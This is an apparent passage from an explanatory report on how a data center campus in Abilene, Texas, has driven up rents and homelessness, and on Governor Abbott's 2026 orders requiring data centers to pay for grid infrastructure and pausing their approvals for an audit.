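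Michael Prado, a caseworker at the local shelter Hope Haven, told KUT that a federal limit bars some families he helps from spending more than $1,020 a month on a one-bedroom home, including utilities, and that he can't find anything at that price. The shelter had rarely housed children before, but he had recently needed car seats to transport them. Some of the people asking him for help worked at the data center or had just lost their jobs there. Rosten Callarman of Habitat for Humanity told Chow that families had begun appearing in homeless encampments after landlords doubled their rent.

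These accounts come from people who work with the poorest residents, and neither investigation includes a citywide count of evictions or homelessness. But the accounts fit the other evidence. In June, Abilene Christian University reported that more than 100 incoming students had nowhere to live in the fall, and it planned to reopen an old residence hall.

The data center is only one cause of Abilene's housing shortage. Gene Reed, who heads the Abilene Housing Authority, said the city already lacked about 5,600 homes. Three universities and an Air Force base that is preparing for a larger mission also add to demand. But several thousand workers arriving within two years would strain the housing supply in a city of about 126,000 people. The construction boom also slows homebuilding by competing for electricians. Gene Lantrip, an Abilene homebuilder, told The Texas Tribune that a house now takes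 him two months longer to finish.

Renters have paid much of the cost, while landlords have gained. A rent increase of nearly 50 percent, to $2,600 a month, adds about $850 a month, or $10,200 a year. If 2,200 households paid that much more, their extra rent would roughly equal the $22.6 million a year that the city expects in property tax. Some of that rent goes to landlords who live in Abilene, so the city as a whole does not lose the full amount. But the tax revenue compensates tenants only if the city spends it on them.

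Mayor Weldon Hurt did not respond to KUT, and Mayo's office said she was unavailable. Hurt had told TIME in February that the data center had brought thousands of jobs and that the city had recently approved a 1,000-unit housing project. The project would cover less than a fifth of the earlier shortage. Peters said the market was responding to the demand. In 2025, the council also approved two more RV parks for workers.

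Residents disagree about who is to blame. Lexi Smith, whose family lives across the street from the site, complained of traffic, damaged roads and worse air and water. "We got taken, we got robbed," she said. Diana Luna, a candidate for the state legislature, criticized the promises city leaders had made. Prado did not blame city leaders and said he did not hate the data center, though he wanted the city to learn from what had happened.

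Crusoe told TIME that it was a "long-term community partner" and, like Oracle, pointed to the property tax that the city expects from the campus. Crusoe and Lancium have promised to support scholarships, science education and local nonprofits. These benefits could last for decades, whereas the worst of the housing shortage may ease as construction ends. The shortage could take a while to ease, however, because work on the Microsoft buildings continues into 2027 and developers are building other data centers in neighboring counties.

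### The Texas measures of 2026

On 10 June 2026, Governor Greg Abbott told the Public Utility Commission and ERCOT, the grid operator, to make data centers pay for the electrical infrastructure they need, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs PUC And ERCOT To Shield Texans* (2026). His letter also called for new data centers to add generation to the grid, and for closed-loop water systems and yearly reports on electricity and water use, according to FOX 4's *Texas Gov. Abbott calls for regulations on data centers, contrasting previous stance*.

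On 3 August Governor Abbott went further and ordered an audit of every data center going through ERCOT's process for connecting to the grid. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026) states that the agencies must finish it "before any data center project moves forward," so news reports called it a pause or moratorium. ERCOT had requests for 474 gigawatts, more than five times the state's record peak demand, and about 90 percent of the new requests came from data centers. Each project must disclose its owners, its power and water plans, and any tax breaks it receives or expects.

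Governor Abbott's order to pause data center approvals could delay about 300 large data centers but did not cover many others (KERA News, 2026, *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals*). ERCOT had already planned to audit several proposals (Cobler, 2026, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals*) and expected to finish by December (Weber, 2026, *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December*). In September Abbott extended the pause to environmental permits. Regulators were reviewing those permits again by 18 November (Rains, 2026, *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*).

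Crusoe (2026) welcomed the audit, including the disclosure of tax incentives. The audit posed little risk to the company's Abilene campus, which already had its grid connection and most of its buildings. Delays to rival projects might also make finished data centers more valuable. The risk was greater for Crusoe's newer projects, and even in Abilene the permit pause may have delayed its application for 41 more gas turbines.

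The audit does not cancel the city's abatements or the state's sales tax exemption. The state legislature is a bigger risk for the campus, because it meets in January 2027 and the exemption's cost keeps growing. If lawmakers ended the exemption for future purchases, including those by data centers already in the program, Oracle would pay the tax the next time it replaced the computers in Abilene.
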